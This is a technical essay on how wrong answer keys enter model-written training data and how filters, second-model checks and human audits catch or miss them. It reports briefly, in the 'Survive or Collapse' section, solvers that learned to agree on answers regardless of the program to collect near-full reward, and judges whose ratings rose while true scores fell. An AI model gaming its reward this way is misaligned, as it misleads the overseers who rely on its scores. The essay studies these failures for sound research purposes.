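4. *Set a threshold.* The developer decides how many attempts must agree and discards the tasks that fall short.

This works very well against random errors. For the earlier model that miscounts 20% of the time, checking each key against one fresh attempt cuts the share of wrong keys from 20% to about 1.5%. Requiring two fresh attempts to match the key cuts it to about 0.1%, but discards 36% of the correct keys.

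When the model has a stable misconception, the same filter raises the share of wrong keys. For example, if a model misreads "at most" on 92% of attempts and answers correctly on the rest, filtering raises the share of wrong keys on questions containing that phrase from 92% to about 99%.

Rewording a question sometimes exposes a model's misreading of a particular phrase. A model that misreads "at most 7" may read "7 or less" correctly, and its two answers will then differ. But the model also writes the new wording. If it restates "at most 7" as "below 7", the new question contains the misreading, and the model will get the same wrong count for both versions.

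### What happens to 1,000 tasks

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tasks, of which 800 have correct keys, 150 have scattered errors and 50 have errors from stable misconceptions. The filter keeps 90% of the tasks with correct keys, 10% of those with scattered errors and 90% of those with errors from misconceptions. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Type of key | Before filtering | Share kept | After filtering |
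|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 90% | 720 |
| Scattered error | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Stable misconception | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 78% | 780 |

The number of wrong keys falls from 200 to 60, which lowers the error rate from 20% to 7.7%. Misconceptions, however, grow from a quarter of the wrong keys to three quarters, and their share of all tasks rises slightly, from 5% to 5.8%.

Running the filter again at the same rates would leave about 690 tasks with an error rate of 6.1%, and nearly all the remaining errors would be misconceptions. More passes could not bring the rate below 5.9% (50/850), because the filter keeps correct keys and misconceptions equally often.

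### Fresh attempts and reworded questions

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly all of these steps. The model receives only the name of a topic, such as abstract algebra, and writes a question, a worked solution and an answer. It then solves the question in a fresh conversation, rewords it and solves it again. Both new answers must match the original one. The current version of the model then attempts the question several more times, and the filter discards the task if every attempt gives the original answer, since the model has little left to learn from it.

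Training uses an answer that passes the filter as a hint instead of a target. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, sees the question, the solution and the answer. The student sees only the question and writes a response, and training moves the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's.

Sick and colleagues tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. When the model answered without step-by-step reasoning, training on the filtered tasks raised its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 37.5% to 47.7%. Training on unfiltered tasks raised it to 42.7%, so the filters accounted for about half the gain. Adding the two agreement checks brought accuracy to 45.4%, and also discarding the mastered tasks brought it to 47.7%. With reasoning switched on, the model already scored 69.9% before training and improved only to 71.1%, so much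 of the gain without reasoning may come from abilities it already had.

Sick and colleagues also turned off the filters and replaced some answers with wrong ones. With 75% replaced, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 40.8%, while the accuracy of a model trained to imitate the same data fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. The researchers explain that a wrong hint affects the teacher only as far as the model finds it plausible. This protects well against answers the model would normally reject, but not against a stable misconception, which is the answer it finds most plausible. The researchers acknowledge that their checks measure self-consistency and that "consistent errors still enter training."

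The rule against mastered tasks, like R-Zero's filter, discards some misread tasks as too easy. But with a 92% misreading rate and eight attempts, about half of these tasks would remain.

### A clear lead in the vote

DiagEvo, the self-play system in *Learning What to Practice*, filters questions by how the solver's answers split. The solver answers each question 12 times, and the most common answer becomes the key. That answer must get between three and nine votes, a difficulty rule much like R-Zero's. It must also get at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. A seven-to-four split passes, but six to four fails because another 12 attempts could easily reverse the result.

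Adding the second rule raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 points, to 72.3%. A looser ratio of 1.2 gave 71.6% and a stricter one of 2.0 gave 71.3%.

The researchers also checked voted answers against answers that people had verified, using 200 new questions per round. Without the vote-lead rule or DiagEvo's memory of past errors, the share of voted answers that were correct fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, a solver trained with the memory got 72% right, and one trained with both got 75%. The difference between those two solvers is only six questions, so it could be chance. These figures cover all 200 questions, including any that the filter would have discarded, so they don't measure the accuracy of the answer keys used in training.

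A wrong answer can win the vote by a clear lead. If the solver misreads a question the same way on 60% of attempts and gets it right on 30%, a typical vote is seven to four for the wrong answer, which passes both rules.

DiagEvo's memory has the same weakness. A separate model compares a response that matches the key with one that doesn't, and records the likely cause of the difference. The proposer then writes new questions about that cause. One recorded cause was failing to check whether a solution fits the original equation. For the sum of all solutions to √(x + 6) = x, an early response squared both sides, accepted 3 and −2, and answered 1. A later response excluded −2, which doesn't satisfy the original equation, and correctly answered 3.

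Over this period, average agreement on questions about checking solutions rose from 48% to 75%. DiagEvo marks a cause as mastered when agreement reaches 70% and stops targeting it directly. If the solver had instead learned to skip the check almost every time, agreement would also have been high, and DiagEvo would still have marked the cause as mastered. *Learning What to Practice* acknowledges that a shared error can produce high agreement and pass the filter.

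### Which tasks enter training, and how training rewards them

A filter decides which tasks a model trains on, and the reward decides what the model learns from them. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied the two separately. Qwen3-4B-Base played both roles. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer wrote a Python program and an input, and the solver predicted the output. The researchers changed three settings:

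- *The gate*, their term for the admission rule. When it is on, a program must run successfully and give the same output twice. When it is off, any task in the right format enters training.
- *The solver's reward*. A grounded reward compares each answer with Python's output. An agreement reward is the share of the solver's 16 answers that match the one it is scoring.
- *The proposer's reward*. The proposer earns more when the solver fails more often. A grounded reward measures failure against Python's output, and an ungrounded one uses the output that the proposer itself claimed.

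A repeat of the experiment used a small artificial language with 15 operations, such as addition, maximum and "if". Each valid expression gives exactly one whole number, which avoids the complications of real Python output. The table shows accuracy after training. Accuracy before training was about 0.14 for Python and 0.53 for the artificial language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
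|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, all three runs with the gate improved and all four without it collapsed, whatever the reward. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give matching answers regardless of the program, and within about 200 steps they were earning almost the full reward with almost no correct answers. Solvers with a grounded reward failed because the tasks filled up with programs whose output depended on details such as the random ordering of a set or the display of decimals, so Python's output on one run wasn't a reliable answer key.

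In the artificial language, which has no ambiguous outputs, the grounded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy, while the agreement-trained solvers still got much worse. The test had only 150 questions, so each score could be off by about eight points. The small gains with the gate on are therefore uncertain, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be due to chance.

#### Faster collapse with a better-informed proposer

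The Python run with a grounded proposer collapsed faster than the run with an ungrounded one when the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to reach agreement, whether or not the agreed answer is right.

The evidence for the paradox is weak. It rests on how fast accuracy fell in two runs that both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher accuracy. The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The result does show that checking the proposer's work against Python doesn't protect a solver whose own reward doesn't depend on Python.

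#### A leaking gate

The researchers then let a fixed share of the failed programs, the *leak rate*, through the gate, using the ungrounded proposer and the agreement reward. They tested leak rates of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 100%. At a leak rate of 5%, one failed program in 20 gets through, so the share of bad tasks in training also depends on how many programs fail.

The training figures showed the problem at a lower leak rate than the separate tests did. At a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its accuracy on separate output-prediction tasks barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but only 0.004 at 40%. On a broader test that included other kinds of task, the solver scored 0.33 at the 40% leak, far below the 0.62 it reached with no leak but slightly above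 its starting score of 0.31. A developer who compared the 0.33 only with the starting score would miss the collapse.

Starting with a strict gate didn't make a later leak safe. In one run, the researchers introduced a 5% leak after 150 steps, and accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. But the same leak did almost no damage when it was there from the start, so some of this difference may be variation between runs.

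### Stable training can preserve false beliefs

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability. This is reasonable given their Python results, although they left out one of the four gated combinations. But stable training only means that accuracy doesn't collapse. The model can still give wrong answers and become more confident in them.

In the researchers' own figures, the agreement reward exceeded the solver's true accuracy by 0.16 even with no leak. The average agreement reward on a task can exceed accuracy only when a wrong answer is the most common one. For example, if 70% of the answers are correct and the other 30% all give the same wrong answer, the average reward is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, below the accuracy of 0.7. Because the gap on any one task is at most 1, an average gap of 0.16 means that a wrong answer was the most common on at least 16% of the training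 tasks, provided that the researchers measured both quantities on the same responses. The agreement reward was strengthening those wrong answers during a run that counts as stable.

The gate checks only that a program has one definite output, so the programs based on a misreading of "at most" in Chauhan and colleagues' experiments would also pass.

### How many wrong keys training can tolerate

In some studies of fixed, human-written tasks, wrong keys appeared fairly harmless. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. With a set probability, they reversed every test result for all the responses to a problem, swapping passes and failures. They drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up.

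The average score late in training was 0.890 without these errors. It stayed within one percentage point of that at error rates up to 20%, was about two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The test set had only 90 problems, and the true effect at the 20% error rate could plausibly range from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

The tolerance has a simple explanation. Training compares each response with the others in its group, and reversing all the results reverses the direction of the update. If this happens with probability p, the average update is

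(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

where A is the update from correct results. At p = 0.3, the average update is 40% as strong but still points the right way. This holds before *clipping*, a common limit on the size of updates.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a more general condition, using Youden's index:

J = (1 − FNR) − FPR

This is the share of correct answers that a check accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In their mathematical model, the share of wrong answers, w, changes at the rate

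dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J and the leading minus sign is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below. A check that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5. Training then takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect check but ends in the same place, which Rad and colleagues describe as "rate, not fate." Their experiments with artificial errors on Python tasks also showed learning reverse when J fell below zero.

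#### Random and systematic errors

These results depend on errors that don't follow a pattern the model can learn. In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, a problem whose results were reversed one time usually had correct results the next, but a self-written key based on a misconception is wrong every time. Plesner and colleagues say their artificial errors don't model mistakes that a check consistently misses.

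*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error systematic if some feature of the response brings it about, for example a particular keyword or layout. It points out that a model can learn to trigger such errors but not random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic errors slowed training, stopped the model from improving further or made training collapse, depending on the kind of error.

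Averaging J across tasks can hide this problem. On the "at most 7" question with the false key 1, the check rejects every correct answer. If the solver's only wrong answer is 1, the check also accepts every wrong answer, so J is −1. In the earlier example, 720 of the 780 filtered tasks have correct keys, each with J = 1. Even if all 60 wrong keys have J = −1, the average is 0.85. The check then looks very good, but training on the 45 misconception tasks moves the model towards the wrong answer.

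Plesner and colleagues also replaced the real test results with the verdicts of model judges, whose errors are less random. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the judge's ratings kept rising while the true score fell. These were single runs, and the smaller judge also made more mistakes, so the results don't isolate the effect of less random errors.

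*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) provides more direct evidence on keys that repeat a model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems whose keys were wrong answers from the same model. The model scored 9% lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct keys, and no better than when rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. During training it earned 149% more reward than with correct keys, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop."

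About 16% of the "incorrect" keys from *Spurious Rewards* turned out to be correct, which had made training on incorrect answers look less harmful than it is. The experiments that excluded these correct keys also found that keys chosen at random left the model worse than before training. This is consistent with the tolerance for random errors, because a random key stays wrong each time the problem comes up, whereas a randomly reversed grading result is usually right the next time.

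#### Why self-play may tolerate less

A wrong key in a fixed task set affects only the solver, but in self-play the solver's mistakes can also change the next round's questions, keys and filter. Suppose a model misreads a phrase on 60% of attempts, and training on the misread keys raises that to 80%. More of the next round's keys will be wrong, and each wrong key will be more likely to pass a filter that compares it with a fresh attempt, because the chance that the attempt repeats the misreading has also risen from 60% to 80%.

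Pu and colleagues argue that their leak-rate results show this lower tolerance. Their gate accepts every valid program and some of the failed ones. The leak rate is the share of failed programs it accepts, so its J is 1 minus the leak rate. At a 40% leak rate, J is 0.6, well above zero, but training still collapsed.

The comparison isn't exact, because J describes a check on answers in Rad and colleagues' theory but a check on programs here. The solver in the leak experiment was also rewarded for agreement, which can favor a wrong answer even when the gate is perfect. Showing that self-play itself lowers the tolerance would also require training a solver on a fixed set of tasks with the same leak rate and reward.

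## Checking with a second model

A model's own repeated attempts can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. A second model might, if it doesn't make the same mistake. Developers use one in four main ways:

- *Blind solving*: the second model answers the question without seeing the key, and a program compares the two answers.
- *A second reference program*: the second model writes its own program from the specification, and a computer runs both programs on the same inputs. Chauhan and colleagues corrected the planted "at most" misreading this way, with keys from a model that lacked it.
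- *Review*: the second model reads the question and the proposed answer and looks for mistakes.
- *A panel*: several models answer or judge, and a majority or unanimous verdict decides.

All four methods take the question as given, so a misreading that the proposer has written into the question can still get through.

### How often two models err together

The benefit of a second model depends on how accurate it is and on whether it errs on the same questions as the first. If the two models have error rates e₁ and e₂, the chance that both are wrong is

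P(both wrong) = e₁·e₂ + ρ · √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if a mistake by one model doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong too. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

With both error rates at 0.2, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Both models are wrong on 4% of questions if ρ = 0 and on 12% if ρ = 0.5. If ρ = 1, they fail on the same 20%, so the second model doesn't help find the first one's errors.

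A more accurate checker can be the better choice even if its errors are more correlated. Suppose the first model is wrong 20% of the time. A checker that is also wrong 20% of the time, with ρ = 0.1, shares an error on 5.6% of questions. One that is wrong only 5% of the time, with ρ = 0.4, shares an error on 4.5%.

### Programs written independently by people

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which several people write programs from the same specification and a vote among the outputs decides the result. Some engineers also proposed running two such programs instead of working out expected outputs by hand, assuming that any output the programs agreed on was correct. Developers who check an answer key with a second reference program make the same assumption. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people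 are trying the approach again because models can write programs cheaply.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. The programs were very reliable, with six never failing and the worst failing on just under 1% of the tests.

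Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Judging by the paper's test statistic, independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared faults came from misconceptions about geometry. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. About half of the 45 faults involved at least two programs, and Knight and Leveson didn't attribute the shared ones to the specification. They suggest that compilers and testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common misconceptions, much as a consistency filter does.

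The result comes from small programs written for one problem. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper claims only that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it is useless.

### Both wrong, or wrong in the same way

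If a second model answers the question without seeing the key, a false key goes undetected only if both models give the same wrong answer. When both are wrong but disagree, comparing their answers still exposes the problem.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 20% wrong, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between their errors. Both models are right on 72 questions, exactly one is right on 16, and both are wrong on 12. If all 12 pairs of wrong answers match, the comparison keeps 84 keys, of which 14% are wrong. If only 60% of the pairs match, about 9% of the kept keys are wrong. In both cases, the comparison also discards eight correct keys because the second model got those questions wrong.

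*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

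Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most when both were wrong. Having the same developer added 2.2 percentage points to the agreement rate on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture added another 7.6. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 13 points more agreement on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

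The questions probably explain some of this agreement. Many models choose a tempting wrong option, whatever their training. If the benchmark's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as making the same mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of apparent errors for more accurate models.

Newer models show a similar pattern in a much smaller experiment. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 15 questions. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 such questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Chance would produce matches on 27% to 38% of these questions, after allowing for each model's preference for particular answer letters, and the Opus result could still be due to chance.

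### A measure that separates different mistakes

The correlation ρ records only whether each model is right or wrong, so it treats two different wrong answers as the same event. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) that tells them apart:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

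Observed agreement is the average chance that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give each option. Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the two models agree only as often as those independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they agree completely.

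In the example with 100 questions, suppose each question has four options and each model puts all its probability on one. Expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.653. If the models choose the same wrong answer on all 12 questions they both miss, observed agreement is 0.84 and κ is 0.54. If they choose different wrong answers on all 12, observed agreement is 0.72 and κ is 0.19. In both cases ρ is 0.5.

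Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

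Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, a larger model gained more from training on a smaller model's answers when the two models were less similar. Differences in accuracy explained part of this relationship, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for them.

### Why a large panel adds little

Correlated errors also limit voting. Zhou's panels often accepted the same wrong answers, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

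effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges count as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as less than 2.6.

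The nine-judge panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On a second set of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges of this accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and the figures for unanimous verdicts imply that they gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

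Correlations between pairs of models' errors don't fully describe a panel. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three get the first question right, and a different pair gets each of the other questions wrong. In another case, all three get the first question wrong, and a different model gets each of the others wrong. In both cases, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair shares one error, as independence predicts. But a unanimous answer can be wrong only in the second case.

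*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few problems, and the answer key may be wrong for some of the 17. The models may also have given different wrong answers. Still, no vote among the 67 could have matched the key on more than 94.8% of the problems.

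### Choosing a model from another family

Developers often pick a checker from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how much this helps by having 15 open models judge true and false claims from five datasets. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. *False agreement* means that both models accept a false claim. Because there are only two possible verdicts, two models that are both wrong about a claim always agree.

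The researchers obtained verdicts from each model's probability of answering "yes" and from *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to predict whether a claim is true from the model's internal activity. They used two kinds of probe for the comparison between families:

| | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
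|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of probe (mass-mean) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Second kind of probe (logistic) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing a second model from another family lowered the correlation (ρ) but barely changed false agreement. In the formula, the correlation term accounts for only about half of false agreement, so even a clear drop in ρ removes about one percentage point. Two families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate, which raised the cross-family figures. Without those models, false agreement with the logistic probes was 8.4% in both columns.

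Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns more by measuring the specific pair than by checking who made the models. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

The family comparison uses probes, while developers usually compare written answers. Chen found small differences in written answers too. The average error correlation within and across families was 0.53 and 0.46, respectively, on a mixture of benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on one harder benchmark.

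#### Finding shared errors without a key

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one is true, so two models that both accept both claims must share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for false agreement.

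Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false one. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check can prove false agreement only in those six. In the other four, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks like an ordinary answer. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

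Checking with a second model would usually miss a stable misconception, because two models that both take "at most 7" to exclude 7 will give wrong answers that agree.

### Another model or another look

A developer could spend the same number of calls on having the first model check its own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared the options with 37 models on nine benchmarks. The checker saw each answer, reasoned about it and ruled it correct or incorrect. Their main measure is

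verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a solver is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, 77% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 17 points over the solver alone. If the checker accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to about 3 points.

Using a checker from a different model family generally gave the largest gains, and self-checking gave the smallest. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training Qwen models to reason made them better at checking other families' solutions but worse at checking their own. One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those by Llama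 3 and Qwen2.5.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of cross-family checking for the strongest models, because a strong model has more wrong answers to remove when it checks weaker solvers than when it checks its own answers. Gains also varied by task, and were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for factual questions, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

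Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, matched the number of reviews more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and models reviewed them in 900 sessions. A program counted how many of the 150 errors the reviews found:

| Two reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in fresh conversations | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
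| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair's advantage is statistically significant, but most of it might come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. On the 29 pieces with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

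The two reviewers still missed many of the same errors. Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54 errors, but they both missed 65, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.31.

A different model wasn't always a better reviewer. In single reviews, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code, while GPT-5.4 scored much higher on tutorials. The small model Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work. The scores combine the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. They are rough because the matching program could credit a report that merely pointed to the right line. Claude's three runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the table uses the best run. Song matched the number of calls but not their cost.

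### What agreement is worth

Developers should measure how often the two models share the kinds of error they are worried about, because an overall agreement rate can obscure these errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 800 keys were correct, 150 had scattered errors and 50 had stable misconceptions. Suppose a second model, solving blind, matches 90% of the correct keys and 4% of the scattered errors. If it also matches 10% of the misconceptions, 1.5% of the keys that pass are wrong, compared with 6% if it matches 80% of them. The overall agreement rate rises only from 73% to 77%.

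The useful measure is how often both models give the same wrong answer. Finding it requires questions with independently established answers, including some that would expose the suspected misconception. Running the second model on the tasks themselves gives only the overall agreement rate.

The checker should also answer before it sees the first model's answer, as Zhou's results showed. A checker reviewing a document has to read it, but the developer can still leave out the earlier conversation and any previous review. In Song's experiment, a fresh conversation alone made no clear difference. Claude did worse when asked for another review in the same conversation, with a combined score of 21.7% compared with 28.6% for a review in a fresh one.

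Agreement then changes the odds that a key is right by a factor that depends on the overlap:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree if the key is right) / P(agree if the key is wrong)

Suppose the first model misreads "at most" in 92% of its keys and gets the other 8% right. If the second model matches 90% of the correct keys and 10% of the misread ones, agreement raises the chance that a key is right from 8% to 44%. If it instead matches 80% of the misread keys, the chance rises only to 9%. When the first model makes the same mistake nearly every time, most of the keys that even a good checker agrees with can still be wrong.

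Developers can discard the keys on which the models disagree or send them to a person, but they also need to check some of the keys on which the models agree. They can choose the ones in which the models are least confident. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close either probe was to changing its verdict. Among the 10% of claims closest to a change, 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random selection.

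## Audits by people on held-out items

Two models can agree on a wrong answer, so a developer eventually needs answers that neither model produced. In a *held-out audit*, people work out the answers to a sample of tasks, and the developer never uses those answers for training, filtering or prompting. Zhou's hidden answers served this purpose in the experiments with judges, but a task written by a model has no hidden answer until somebody works one out.

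### Designing an audit

An audit of self-written tasks can have five steps:

1. Before anyone inspects the tasks, the developer draws one random sample from everything the proposer wrote and another from the tasks that passed the filter.
2. The developer keeps the sampled tasks out of training, along with any reworded copies.
3. Two people who know the subject answer each question separately. They don't see the key, the model's reasoning or each other's answers, and they can reply that the question has no single answer.
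4. If both people match the key, it counts as correct. Otherwise, a third person examines the question and all the answers.
5. For each wrong key, the solver answers the question several times. If it usually gives the same wrong answer, the error is self-confirming.

The samples measure different things. In the earlier example, a consistency filter kept 780 of 1,000 tasks. Random samples from that collection would give these results on average:

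| Sample | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, before filtering | Share of the proposer's keys that are wrong | 20% |
| Tasks that passed the filter | Share of the training keys that are wrong | 7.7% |
| Tasks that the filter rejected | Share of the discarded keys that were correct | 36% |

A developer who audits only the first sample will overestimate the errors in the training data, while auditing only the second won't show how much the filter helped.

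Training on a task affects the fifth step, though not whether the task's key is right. A solver trained on a false key may repeat it, even if the key began as a random error. The developer has to look for reworded copies because proposers repeat themselves, as R-Zero's did with its question about the letters of MATHEMATICS.

### How many items to check

The number of random items needed to estimate an error rate is approximately

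n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Estimating a 20% error rate to within three percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 683 items. For the 7.7% rate after filtering, about 300 items give the same margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that an audit of 300 items finds no errors is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Finding no errors in 300 items therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For 60 items, the limit is about 5%. Both limits assume that the reviewers notice every wrong key. If they miss one in three, the limit for 300 items rises to about 1.5%.

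Random samples are poor at finding rare misconceptions. One that affects 1% of tasks will be missing from a random sample of 300 about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. On average, the sample will contain three affected tasks, which may be too few for anyone to see a pattern.

A *targeted sample* solves this if the developer can guess where to look. Suppose 1% of tasks contain the phrase "at most" and the model misreads it when writing 92% of their keys. If the developer searches for the phrase and checks 30 of the matching tasks at random, about 28 will have wrong keys. Across all tasks, misreading this phrase adds 0.01 × 0.92, or 0.92 percentage points, to the error rate. The developer would greatly overestimate the overall error rate by adding the 30 tasks to the random sample without adjusting for how they were chosen.

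Useful targets include boundary values, unusual notation and topics on which the model has made mistakes before. Auditors should also take a separate sample of answer keys with unanimous votes, because a stable misconception produces little disagreement. After a correction, the targeted sample should also include similar cases.

### Error rates in model-written data

Published audits tend to be small. For Self-Instruct, a 2022 project, GPT-3 wrote about 52,000 instructions with example inputs and outputs, and an expert reviewed 200 of them. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was acceptable in only 58%, and every part of the example was valid in 54%.

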